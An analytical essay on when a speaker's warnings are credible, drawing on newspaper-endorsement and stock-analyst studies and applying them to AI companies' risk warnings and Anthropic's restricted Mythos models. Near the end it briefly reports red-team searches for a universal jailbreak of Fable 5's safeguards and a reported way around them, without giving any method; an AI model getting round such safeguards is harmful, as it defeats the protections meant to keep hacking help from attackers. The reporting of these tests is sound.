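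A speaker who breaks with his party can also be punished for it. One contributor to *A Discussion of Adam Berinsky's Political Rumors* writes that correcting some rumors now turns a surprising source into a "disloyal (and soon, unemployed) party member." Loyal partisans may stop listening to him. But losing his job over the statement is a personal sacrifice, which gives other listeners the explanation that Bill's readers lacked. A member who argues against his group's interest is therefore also arguing against his own if the group punishes dissent severely enough.

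### What counts as a company's own interest

The only companies that appeared as speakers in these experiments were news outlets. The argument below is extrapolated from experiments in which students mostly judged individuals, and people may judge companies differently.

A company is hard to classify because it is both a speaker and a group. Petty and colleagues note that people see a group interest only when they see the group as a coherent whole. If the public thinks of an AI company as a single actor, a company that gives up its own money resembles Bill giving up his scholarship. But if people picture thousands of employees and investors with an executive in charge, an executive who gives up the group's money looks more like Bill arguing against minority students.

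An AI company that withdraws a profitable model because of a safety problem acts against its own financial interest. An audience that sees the company as one actor and believes the loss is real can easily conclude that the company means what it says, so trust should rise. If Priester and Petty's results carry over, many people will then pay less attention to the reasons for the withdrawal. They may not ask how the company tested the model or whether withdrawing it solved the problem, so the company could earn trust for a sincere but mistaken decision.

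Now suppose the company keeps selling the model while its chief executive tells a newspaper that it should stop. The audience's reaction depends largely on who seems likely to lose by the statement. If the board is likely to fire the executive, or if most of the executive's wealth is in company shares, the audience can see a personal sacrifice. If the executive's job and fortune look safe, the loss falls mainly on employees and shareholders, and the audience may wonder whether the executive is disloyal or quarrelling with the board. An engineer who resigns and gives up valuable shares to say the same thing would be easier to understand, though the engineer probably knows less about the company's plans.

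A company can also argue against its industry, for example by asking for strict limits on every AI developer. Competitors may call this disloyal. The public may be surprised, but it can't easily tell what the company would lose, because the limits would also hold back its rivals, much as a carbon tax would hurt coal. The scholarship experiments suggest that in such cases people are surprised and pay closer attention to the arguments, but don't trust the company much more. Closer attention would help a company that has detailed test results and hurt one that offers only general warnings.

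The same announcement can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a company may give something up by halting its own training while also calling for a rule that would make its rivals halt. Some people may trust the company because of the halt and accept the proposed rule without much thought. Others may focus first on the rule, suspect a selfish motive, and decide that the halt was part of the plan.

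All of this assumes that the company's position is still unexpected. Once a company's request for limits becomes as predictable as a student's article in favor of his own group, people may stop reading it closely. Students who enjoyed thinking less than others did hardly noticed whether the arguments in such an article were good or bad.

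## How much a predictable message can still persuade

A message that everybody expects can still carry some information, because the speaker might have said something else. Knight and Chiang worked out how much for newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates (*Media Bias and Influence*, 2008; journal version, Chiang and Knight, 2011). They modeled a reader who knows which way her newspaper leans and allows for it, then tested the model on American voters.

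### A threshold for endorsing

The reader in the model is unsure which of two candidates would make the better president. Her newspaper's editors know more than she does. They gather evidence about the candidates' quality, such as their experience and integrity, and endorse the Democrat if the evidence for the Democrat is strong enough. Editors who lean left settle for weaker evidence, and editors who lean right demand more. The reader can't see the evidence, but she knows how strong it has to be. When the paper endorses the Democrat, her estimate of how much better the Democrat is than the Republican rises by

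update = ρ × φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

The threshold p is the strength of evidence that the editors require to endorse the Democrat, measured in standard deviations from an even balance between the candidates. The evidence follows a bell curve whose height at p is φ(p). The share of the curve below p is Φ(p), so the evidence clears the threshold with probability 1 − Φ(p), which is also how likely the reader thinks a Democratic endorsement is. Dividing φ(p) by 1 − Φ(p) gives the average strength of the evidence that would lead to that endorsement.

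The last symbol, ρ, is how far the reader's opinion would move if she herself saw evidence one standard deviation in the Democrat's favor. It equals σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_ε²), where σ_q measures how unsure she is about the difference between the candidates and σ_ε measures the errors in the editors' evidence. Her opinion moves further when she is less sure and the editors' evidence is more accurate.

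Suppose she rates candidates in points, and both her uncertainty and the editors' errors have a standard deviation of 10. Then ρ is about 7.1 points. An endorsement she thought 90% likely raises her estimate by 1.4 points, and one she thought 10% likely raises it by 12.4. If the editors' errors were three times as large, the 10% likely endorsement would raise it by only 5.5 points, about as much as a 50% likely endorsement from the better-informed paper.

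The table gives the update as a multiple of ρ. It applies equally to a speaker who may or may not warn of a danger.

| Expectation that the speaker will endorse (or warn) | Update if the speaker does | Update if the speaker does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +2.67 | −0.03 |
| 10% | +1.76 | −0.20 |
| 25% | +1.27 | −0.42 |
| 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 75% | +0.42 | −1.27 |
| 90% | +0.20 | −1.76 |
| 99% | +0.03 | −2.67 |

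A newspaper that is 90% likely to endorse the Democrat does so unless its evidence is in the tenth of possible findings least favorable to the Democrat. Readers learn from the endorsement only that the evidence wasn't that bad. A newspaper that is 10% likely to endorse the Democrat does so only if its evidence is in the most favorable tenth.

The surprising endorsement persuades because the editors had to overcome their own leaning to make it. Improbability alone would tell the reader nothing.

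### Why the average update is zero

If a speaker is 90% likely to warn, not warning moves the audience nine times as far as warning does, but happens only one-ninth as often. The average update is therefore zero: 0.9 × 0.195 − 0.1 × 1.755 = 0. This is true for every threshold, because the size of each update is φ(p) divided by the probability of the choice that produced it.

If a reader expects tomorrow's paper, on average, to improve her opinion of Al Gore, she should improve it tonight. So editors can't systematically shift the views of readers who know their leaning, however often they endorse the same party.

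The reader still learns something from the paper, but less when its endorsement is more predictable. Her belief shifts up or down by an average of 0.80ρ when the endorsement is a toss-up, 0.35ρ when it is 90% likely, and 0.05ρ when it is 99% likely.

She learns so little because the editors tell her only which side of the threshold their evidence fell on. If they printed all the evidence and she trusted them to report it honestly, their leaning wouldn't matter. Evidence one standard deviation in Gore's favor would move her by ρ no matter which paper printed it, which is five times as far as an endorsement she had thought 90% likely would move her. The 2009 revision of Chiang and Knight's *Media Bias and Influence* traces this point to earlier theorists, including Randall Calvert, who showed in 1985 that advice is more credible when it comes from an unexpected source. A speaker whose conclusion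 is predictable can therefore still persuade people with details they couldn't have predicted.

### When an expected warner says nothing

The bottom rows of the table suggest that people should pay more attention to a habitual warner's silence than to that speaker's warnings. If they think a speaker is 90% likely to warn and no warning comes, their estimate of the danger should fall by 1.76ρ, the same amount it would rise after a warning from someone who almost never gives one.

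Stock ratings show a similar pattern. Brokers have long been known for recommending that people buy. University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* describes an analysis of 438,000 recommendations by 463 banks and brokerage firms. "Buy" ratings from the firms that gave the fewest did better than those from the firms that gave the most, by half a percentage point a month. When firms downgraded a stock to "hold" or "sell," the advice of the firms that gave the most "buy" ratings did better, by almost as much. Investors therefore had good reason to take notice when one of these firms stopped recommending a stock. These figures measure how good the advice was, not whether investors followed it.

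Silence is harder to interpret than a downgrade because it can have causes unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a speaker has evidence that would justify a warning 90% of the time, but lawyers block any statement 20% of the time, whatever the evidence. The chance of a warning falls to 72%. A warning still moves the audience by 0.20ρ, but silence now moves it by only 0.50ρ in the other direction, instead of 1.76ρ.

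People also have to notice that something is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which some players decided whether to reveal private information to others. These players revealed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Real audiences have even less help, since nobody tells them that a speaker had the chance to issue a warning.

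Less than two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, *The Washington Post* announced that it would not endorse anyone, according to ABC News' *Washington Post becomes second major US newspaper this week to not endorse*. The silence was conspicuous because the paper had last declined to endorse a candidate more than 35 years earlier. The publisher, Will Lewis, acknowledged that people would read the decision "in a range of ways," AllSides' *Washington Post reels from Bezos decision to not endorse* (2024) reported. They might see it as a tacit endorsement of one candidate, a condemnation of the other or an abdication of responsibility.

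More than a quarter of a million readers canceled their digital subscriptions to the *Washington Post* within days of its 2024 decision not to endorse a presidential candidate. University of Colorado Boulder's *What it means when national newspapers won't endorse a presidential candidate* (2024) links the cancellations to reports that the owner, Jeff Bezos, had blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris. Readers who blamed Bezos had no reason to think that the editors had found something wrong with Harris, so they drew conclusions about the newspaper instead. The *Post* also said that it would avoid endorsing presidential candidates in the future. If readers believe that, they should infer nothing about the candidates the next time it doesn't endorse one.

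Chiang and Knight's data can't show how people react when a newspaper endorses nobody, because they left those newspapers out. In their model, every newspaper endorses either the Democrat or the Republican.

### The test on newspaper readers

To test the model, the economists used surveys that questioned hundreds of Americans each day leading up to the 2000 and 2004 elections. The surveys asked how people intended to vote and which newspaper they read most. The final sample had 32,014 people. About 12% answered after their newspaper had published its endorsement, so the economists could compare them with readers of the same paper who answered before the endorsement. This avoids a problem in older studies, where it was often unclear whether newspapers had persuaded their readers or people had chosen newspapers they already agreed with.

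The economists estimated each paper's probability of endorsing the Democrat from its ownership and how its readers had planned to vote before the endorsement. Among the largest papers in 2000, the estimated probability of endorsing Gore ranged from 17% for *The Dallas Morning News* to 90% for *The New York Times*. The economists converted these probabilities into the multipliers in the table above and checked whether endorsements with larger multipliers swayed readers more.

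An endorsement with a multiplier of 1, meaning it was about 38% likely, raised support for the candidate by 2.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time. When the economists ignored expectations and treated all endorsements alike, the average effect was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

These are some of the effects that they calculated for 2000:

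| Newspaper | Endorsed | Estimated probability of that endorsement | Readers who switched to the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The New York Times* | Gore | 90% | 0.5% |
| *The Dallas Morning News* | Bush | 83% | 0.9% |
| *The Washington Post* | Gore | 54% | 2.1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | Bush | 42% | 2.7% |
| *The Denver Post* | Gore | 35% | 3.1% |

Neither the Denver nor the Chicago endorsement was very surprising, although Brown University (2011), where Knight worked, highlighted both as surprising endorsements that had moved about 3% of readers. The economists estimated that the *Sun-Times* was only a little more likely to endorse Gore than Bush. By the same calculation of effect, a Bush endorsement from the *Times* would have moved about 5% of readers.

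No one measured the effect in Denver or Chicago separately. Each figure in the last column is the single estimate of 2.9 points multiplied by that paper's multiplier, so the figures had to follow the model's curve. They are also imprecise. Given the margin of error on the 2.9 points, the true figure for Denver could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

### Where the result weakens

The economists repeated the analysis in many ways, some of them in the 2009 revision. The table shows how far an endorsement with a multiplier of 1 moved readers in several of these analyses. As a rule of thumb, chance alone seldom produces an estimate twice its standard error.

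| Version | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Separate trend over time for each newspaper | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Separate trends for more and less surprising endorsements | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Expectations based on all local residents, not just readers | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Democratic endorsements | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Republican endorsements | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2000 election | 1.5 | 1.7 |
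| 2004 election | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Moderate voters only | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Newspapers with more than five past endorsements on record | 5.1 | 2.4 |

All the estimates are in the predicted direction, but several could be due to chance. The split by election is a problem for the well-known Denver and Chicago figures, which come from 2000, when the effect was weak. The estimate for that year alone implies that the Denver endorsement moved about 1.6% of readers. The economists suggest that editors may have known more about Bush in 2004, when he was the incumbent. That would raise ρ, but they didn't test this explanation.

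The last row checks the main analysis by using each newspaper's past endorsements instead of its readers' voting plans. The main analysis took both the expectations and the results from the same survey. If a paper's early respondents happened to be unusually Democratic, an endorsement of Bush would look surprising and would seem to have won over later respondents. The economists simulated this problem and found that it made little difference.

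Nobody asked the readers what they expected, and someone who mostly reads the sports section may have no idea which candidate the editors will choose. In *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008), Joshua Benton, a journalist who had worked at *The Dallas Morning News*, made a broader complaint that economists who measure newspaper bias fail to separate the editorial pages from the news.

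### Expected endorsements that worked

Newspaper endorsements seem to have persuaded people even when they were predictable. In *The persuasive power of the fourth estate*, Sprick Schuster (2023) studied five presidential elections between 1960 and 1980, when most endorsements went to Republicans. He compared people surveyed shortly before their newspaper's endorsement with people surveyed shortly after it. Support for the endorsed candidate was about 20 percentage points higher in the second group.

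The common Republican endorsements raised support by about 30 points, though they should have done little if expectations mattered as much as Chiang and Knight's model implies. The effect of Democratic endorsements was small and could have been chance, even though they were more often a change of side. Among newspapers whose previous endorsement Sprick Schuster could trace, 45% of those that endorsed a Democrat had not done so four years earlier, compared with 24% for Republicans. Papers that supported the same party twice in a row moved readers by 21 points, slightly more than the average for all papers.

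The effect of an endorsement did depend on how many of the paper's readers already supported the candidate. It was large if fewer than about 48% did, and there was no clear effect otherwise. An endorsement can't win over readers who already plan to vote for the candidate.

This suggests another explanation for the later results. Chiang and Knight estimated expectations largely from readers' voting plans, so the endorsements they classed as surprising were also the ones many readers disagreed with. They anticipated this objection and showed that the effect remained among moderates alone, who were more open to persuasion at any paper. Their check based on past endorsements also supports their explanation. But Sprick Schuster's readers don't seem to have discounted predictable advice, so the later results can't establish that people generally do.

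His estimates should also be treated with some caution. A 20-point jump is very large, and another method that included readers surveyed weeks after the endorsement gave an average of 7 points. And a single previous endorsement is weak evidence of what readers expected.

Casas, Fawaz and Trindade (2014), in *Surprise me if you can*, looked at the opposite problem, unexpected endorsements that fail. They tracked daily prices on Intrade, a website where people bet on the 2008 and 2012 elections. They found weak evidence that a party's odds tended to improve when a newspaper that had usually opposed it gave it an endorsement. But endorsements that clashed with the newspaper's own language had no clear effect. Readers may have thought a newspaper was confused, rather than brave, if it sounded like Democratic politicians all year and then endorsed the Republican.

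The published version, *Surprise me if you can* (2016), found the largest effect for endorsements that broke with a newspaper's record but fit its content. Expectation alone can't explain this, since readers presumably didn't expect endorsements that broke with both either. However, the study measured the effect in betting prices, which reflect what traders thought would happen, not whether the endorsements changed any reader's mind.

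### If the audience gets the bias wrong

Chiang and Knight assume that readers know exactly how biased their newspaper is. If they don't, their updates no longer average out to zero. Suppose a reader thinks a newspaper is neutral, but it actually endorses Democrats 90% of the time. Each endorsement moves her by 0.80ρ toward the endorsed candidate, so on average the newspaper shifts her by 0.64ρ toward Democrats. Editors who can hide their bias therefore have an influence that openly partisan editors don't.

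Too much suspicion also misleads people. Suppose an audience thinks a speaker is 90% likely to warn of danger, but the speaker actually warns only when the evidence is worse than average, which is half the time. Each warning raises the audience's estimate of the danger by only 0.20ρ, while each silence lowers it by 1.76ρ. The estimate falls by 0.78ρ on average, so the audience ends up more complacent than if it had never listened to this honest speaker.

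Mistaken beliefs about bias might also explain the success of Republican endorsements between 1960 and 1980. In the 1960s, critics began accusing the press of favoring liberals. Sprick Schuster suggests that readers who believed them could have found a Republican endorsement surprising even though such endorsements were common, but he says he can't test this. Readers may also be unsure or disagree about a speaker's bias, as often happens when they can't tell what a company stands to gain.

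### If the message comes more than once

The model covers one message from one newspaper. If editors printed the same endorsement of Gore every week, the later ones would add as little as the imaginary Foster's monthly calls for a fuel tax. At most, a careful reader would learn that nothing since the first one had changed the editors' minds, which could be worth knowing after a scandal but not after an ordinary week.

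A repeated message is more informative if the speaker examines new evidence each time. Even then, an audience that has followed the speaker for years may have learned that the speaker draws the same conclusion from almost any evidence. An AI company that issues a warning after every new model could face such an audience.

Other sources also compete with the speaker. In the 2009 revision, endorsements with a multiplier of 1 moved people by 3.9 points if they read a newspaper at least as often as they watched network news, but had no clear effect on people who watched more often than they read. These viewers may have already learned what they wanted to know about the candidates, or they may have missed the endorsement. People who followed politics closely moved by 5.3 points and everyone else by 0.3, which suggests that missing the endorsement was at least part of the reason.

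### If people don't correct for bias

Readers in the model discount correctly for a newspaper's bias, but real people often discount too little, as Cruz and colleagues found in other settings. At the extreme, people might ignore bias altogether and move by the same amount, δ, toward whichever candidate a newspaper endorses. A newspaper that endorses the Democrat with probability P would then shift readers toward the Democrat by an average of 2δ(P − 0.5). That average is 0.8δ for a newspaper that is 90% likely to endorse the Democrat and zero for a neutral one. A biased speaker would therefore gain by repeating the same message, because nobody would discount it for being predictable.

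Chiang and Knight tested which kind of reader was more realistic by including both effects in the same analysis. The effect that depended on expectations rose to 5.5 points, and the one that was the same for every endorsement came out at −2.0, which could easily be chance. They conclude that readers correct for bias completely. The data fit that conclusion better than no correction at all, but the margin of error also allows for partial correction. Every endorsement might still move readers by up to about 1.3 points, regardless of who makes it. In that case, a newspaper that was 90% likely to endorse the Democrat would win the party an average of about one point among its readers, even if most of them knew in advance whom it would endorse.

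## When people disagree about where the speaker's interest lies

People who hear an AI company warn about its own technology disagree about whether the warning helps or hurts the company, whereas regular readers of a newspaper can usually agree on which party it favors.

### Two kinds of company

Suppose a company knows whether its new model poses a high or a low risk, and the public has only the company's word. A company that loses business by warning does so 60% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is low. One that gains business by warning does so 95% of the time if the risk is high and 80% of the time if it is low. Before the company speaks, listeners think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. (All these figures are invented.)

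Suppose 200 of 1,000 such models are high-risk. Companies that lose by warning would warn about 120 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800, so 60% of their warnings would be correct. Companies that gain by warning would warn about 190 of the 200 and 640 of the other 800, so 23% of their warnings would be correct. A listener who is sure which kind of company is speaking should put the chance that its warning is correct at 60% for the first kind or 23% for the second.

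A listener who thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely should end up at 30%, not at about 41%, which is halfway between them. Companies that gain by warning do it about four times as often as the others, so after hearing a warning, the listener should think there is an 81% chance that the company gains by it. A company that loses by warning therefore looks more self-interested once it warns.

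| Belief that the company loses by warning, beforehand | The same belief after a warning | Belief that the risk is high, after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 68% | 48% |
| 75% | 42% | 38% |
| 50% | 19% | 30% |
| 25% | 7% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 24% |
| 0% | 0% | 23% |

Even slight suspicion makes a warning substantially less persuasive. A listener who is 90% sure that the company loses by warning ends up at 48%, instead of the 60% they would reach if they were certain, so the remaining doubt removes more than a quarter of what the warning would have added. Once the listener is less than 50% sure, further suspicion makes little difference because the warning already adds little.

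Two listeners can therefore start with the same view of the risk and the technical facts, hear the same warning and end up 24 points apart, because one is 90% sure the company loses by warning and the other is 90% sure it gains.

News about the company's finances can also change what people believe about the risk. Suppose the listener who ended up at 30% later reads that the company lost its largest customer because of the warning, and becomes certain that the company loses by warning. The listener's belief in a high risk should rise to 60%, even though the article contained nothing about the model. If the listener instead reads that orders doubled, and concludes that the company gains by warning, that belief should fall to 23%.

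### Investors who trusted biased advice

The example assumes that listeners consider the company's interest at all. Many people don't, even when their own money is at stake. Securities analysts, who work for brokerages and recommend stocks to investors, have reasons to be too positive. "Buy" ratings tend to bring in more trading commissions than "sell" ratings, and a company's managers may stop talking to analysts who criticize it. The pressure is greater on *affiliated* analysts, whose bank has helped the company sell its shares or bonds and may hope to do so again.

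*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares how large and small investors responded to this advice on the New York Stock Exchange. The working-paper version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004), matches 173,950 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 with trading in the shares of about 2,400 companies. Fewer than 5% of analysts' ratings were "sell" or "strong sell." On a five-point scale, affiliated analysts rated stocks about a quarter of a point higher than unaffiliated analysts did.

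The economists couldn't see who was trading, so they went by the size of each trade. They attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and trades over $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds. A trade counted as a purchase if the buyer had demanded to trade immediately and as a sale if the seller had. They then compared the balance of purchases and sales on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day with the usual balance for that stock and type of investor. These were the reactions to unaffiliated analysts:

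| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, with about twice the reaction |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if every positive or neutral rating were one step worse than it sounded, while small traders followed the ratings literally. When the analyst was affiliated, large traders responded even less to "buy" and "strong buy" ratings, but small traders responded just as they did to unaffiliated analysts.

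An investor who took the ratings literally would have bought on every "buy" or "strong buy" and sold on every "sell" or "strong sell." Over the following year, this strategy trailed the market by 4.5% when based on unaffiliated analysts' ratings and by 17.8% when based on affiliated analysts' ratings.

Small investors may not have known which banks had worked for which companies. That could explain why they treated affiliated analysts like the others, but not why they took the ratings literally, since anyone who followed the ratings could have noticed that analysts almost never said "sell." Small traders also showed no special response to advice from brokerages that had never helped any company sell its securities, even though the independence of these brokerages was fairly easy to discover.

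Trades are an imperfect guide to beliefs, and some large traders may have reacted less to "buy" ratings because they already had the information. But that wouldn't easily explain why they sold when an analyst told them to hold.

The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect. Anyone who looked into the analysts' incentives could see that they pushed ratings upward, but people who look into AI companies' incentives reach opposite conclusions about warnings. People may therefore take the same warning literally, discount it or give it extra weight.

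Even with stock analysts, knowing who paid them wasn't enough to tell which way every statement was biased. In a follow-up study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts gave more favorable recommendations than unaffiliated ones but lower earnings forecasts. The lower forecasts may have served the same interest, since they are easier for a company to beat.

### How a warning might pay

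An investor who hears that AI is immensely powerful and dangerous may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely, and want to own part of one. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) calls this an effective message for fundraising. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. His argument is both a warning and a reason to invest in Anthropic. The company raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors.

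Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts the podcast *Communication Breakdown*, said in an online discussion that the warnings were partly meant to raise money. He also thought executives were justifying their companies' existence, trying to engage an audience and perhaps indulging their egos.

Warnings about jobs can serve more directly as advertising. According to Axios, Amodei has said that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs. Employers may take what office workers hear as a threat to be an offer to cut payroll. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has warned of extreme disruption and argued that the public will accept it only if AI supports the military. Palantir's investors could take that as a description of the company's market.

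Publicity could also help companies influence the law, but critics disagree about what kind of law the companies want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, analyzes the argument that talk of AI causing human extinction lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves. Other critics suspect that companies want strict rules because these would hurt their rivals more. If a law required every developer to pay for months of safety tests, a company with billions of dollars could afford it, while a small competitor might have to close. A company could want voluntary rules for itself and strict ones for others, but the same law can't provide both.

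The philosophical paper also questions whether talk of extinction brings in investment at all. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investors and that people then became more worried about how fast AI was developing. In that case, warnings and investment would have increased together even if no investor had cared about the warnings.

A company can also profit from a warning without having made it for that reason. A doctor who warns patients about a disease may sell more vaccines as a result, but the sales don't make the warning insincere. To discount the warning, the patients have to believe that the doctor would have given it even if the disease were rare. In the invented example, that corresponds to the 80% chance that a company that gains by warning will warn when the risk is low.

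### How a warning might cost

The strongest reason to think that warnings hurt companies is that lawyers can quote them in court. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) considers what companies risk by studying models deliberately trained to misbehave. The research could alarm the public, give governments a reason to regulate, and make it easier to prove that a company knew its products might be unsafe. A court might then be more likely to find the company negligent if something went wrong.

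Specific warnings should carry more legal risk than general ones. A lawyer can make much more use of an executive's statement that the company's current model deceives its users than of a statement that AI might one day be catastrophic. A listener who knows this has a reason, apart from any evidence offered, to believe specific warnings more readily than general ones.

Companies also seem worried about public hostility. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI in time for the 2028 election. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that AI executives were scaring the public. Fast Company Middle East accepted that companies shouldn't hide the risks but questioned whether their marketing departments were letting fear define their brands. The hostility has put executives in physical danger. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*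 describes a criminal complaint against a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening to kill everyone at the company's headquarters.

Some executives think the warnings reflect genuine concern, according to Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo. He also suggested to Axios that such honesty could make up for a lack of government regulation without slowing the companies' growth. So even people who believe the warnings can see an advantage in them.

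Another argument for sincerity is that some of the warnings are older than the products. Fast Company Middle East points out that OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit because they thought the technology was too risky for the profit motive alone to shape. They had no chatbot to advertise then, but they did need donors and researchers, and a reputation for caution might have attracted both. Early warnings are also better evidence about the founders' original motives than about a large company's motives years later, because a company can start warning out of worry and continue partly because the warnings turn out to be useful.

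Both sides can point to real effects because a company has several interests at once. Investors can reward a frightening message within months, while voters may take years to get a law passed. Someone who thinks executives plan for the next funding round will conclude that they gain from the message, while someone who thinks they plan for the next decade may conclude that they lose.

A warning can also hurt the industry while helping the company that gives it. Suppose a warning shrinks the market for AI by 10%, but customers decide that the company is the safest supplier, so its market share rises from 20% to 25%. The company's sales would grow by an eighth. Its rivals would have good reason to complain both that the warning was bad for business and that the company was profiting from it.

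### The model that Anthropic kept from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to start repairs before then, so it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

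Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and behavior, attributes the decision largely to these hacking skills. Anthropic concluded that other catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, remained low. A footnote says that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing dangerous models, did not require the company to withhold this one.

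That footnote can support either view of Anthropic's motives. If a rule had forced the decision, people would have learned little from it, as with the court-ordered oil cleanup. A voluntary decision is better evidence of what the company's leaders believed, but commercial reasons could also more easily explain it.

The other details were just as ambiguous. AI companies charge for their models by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word.

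| What Anthropic did | Why it looked costly | Why it looked profitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept its most capable model off the open market | It gave up sales and gave rivals time to catch up | It may not have had the computing capacity to serve everyone anyway |
| Offered up to $100 million of free use | It paid for other organizations' security work | Large customers could try a model that would later cost them $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written |
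| Published evidence of the danger | Regulators and lawyers could use it | It also showed how capable the model was |
| Worked with well-known companies | Some of them were competitors, who could study the model | Their participation made Anthropic's claims more believable |

Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview in April. The suggestion that it was short of computing capacity is based on its release of a similar model two months later, which it planned to remove from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. If capacity was just as scarce in April, Anthropic gave up less revenue than it seemed to.

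Some people accepted Anthropic's explanation at once. On the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026) published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated Anthropic's documents as alarming evidence about computer security.

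Altman called Anthropic's warning "fear-based marketing." He runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, so he had an obvious reason to belittle a model that Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. An audience that discounts Anthropic's warning because Anthropic might profit from it should discount Altman's charge too. The charge was slightly awkward for him because he has also warned of catastrophe, and people could call that marketing too. But he could reply that only Anthropic's warnings were insincere, so the charge probably did him very little harm.

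### Evidence about the model's abilities

Anthropic backed its claims with some evidence that outsiders could check. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all these flaws by the day of the announcement.

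Describing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic reveals the document, anyone can recompute the code and check whether it matches. A match would confirm that Anthropic already had the details in April, whatever people think of its motives. It wouldn't show that the model found the flaws without help, or how much damage a public release would have done.

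Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that by June such models had helped defenders secure critically important software. The claim comes from the seller's announcement of new products, so it deserves less weight than the repairs themselves.

But even proof of the danger can't settle the argument about marketing, because a company that gains by warning also has reason to warn when the danger is real. In the invented example, a listener who first sees a 50% chance that the company gains by warning raises it to 81% after hearing a warning. That figure should fall only to 61% if tests then prove that the risk is high, and rise to 89% if they prove that it is low. So Altman could have been right about Anthropic's motives even if Anthropic was right about the model.

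### The June release

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It charged $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. It also gave its security partners the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

People could easily get different impressions of the release from the news coverage. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) has a photo caption saying that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the restriction in the headline. Nolan's readers might think that Anthropic had changed its mind as soon as it was ready to sell, while Bloomberg's might think that it had removed the dangerous part.

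Fable 5 was not the model that Anthropic had withheld, and the company had already said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screened for requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

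Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method for getting around the safeguards in general, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't rule such methods out completely.

The timing gave skeptics some support. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, apparently published only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards it would need. On June 9 it described its safeguards as robust enough. It may have finished the work that week, lowered its standard, or stopped waiting for safeguards that were precise as well as strong. It admitted in June that it had accepted stricter safeguards than it wanted in order to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

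Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, so it lost the sales anyway. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls.

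In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the safeguards made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on sale.

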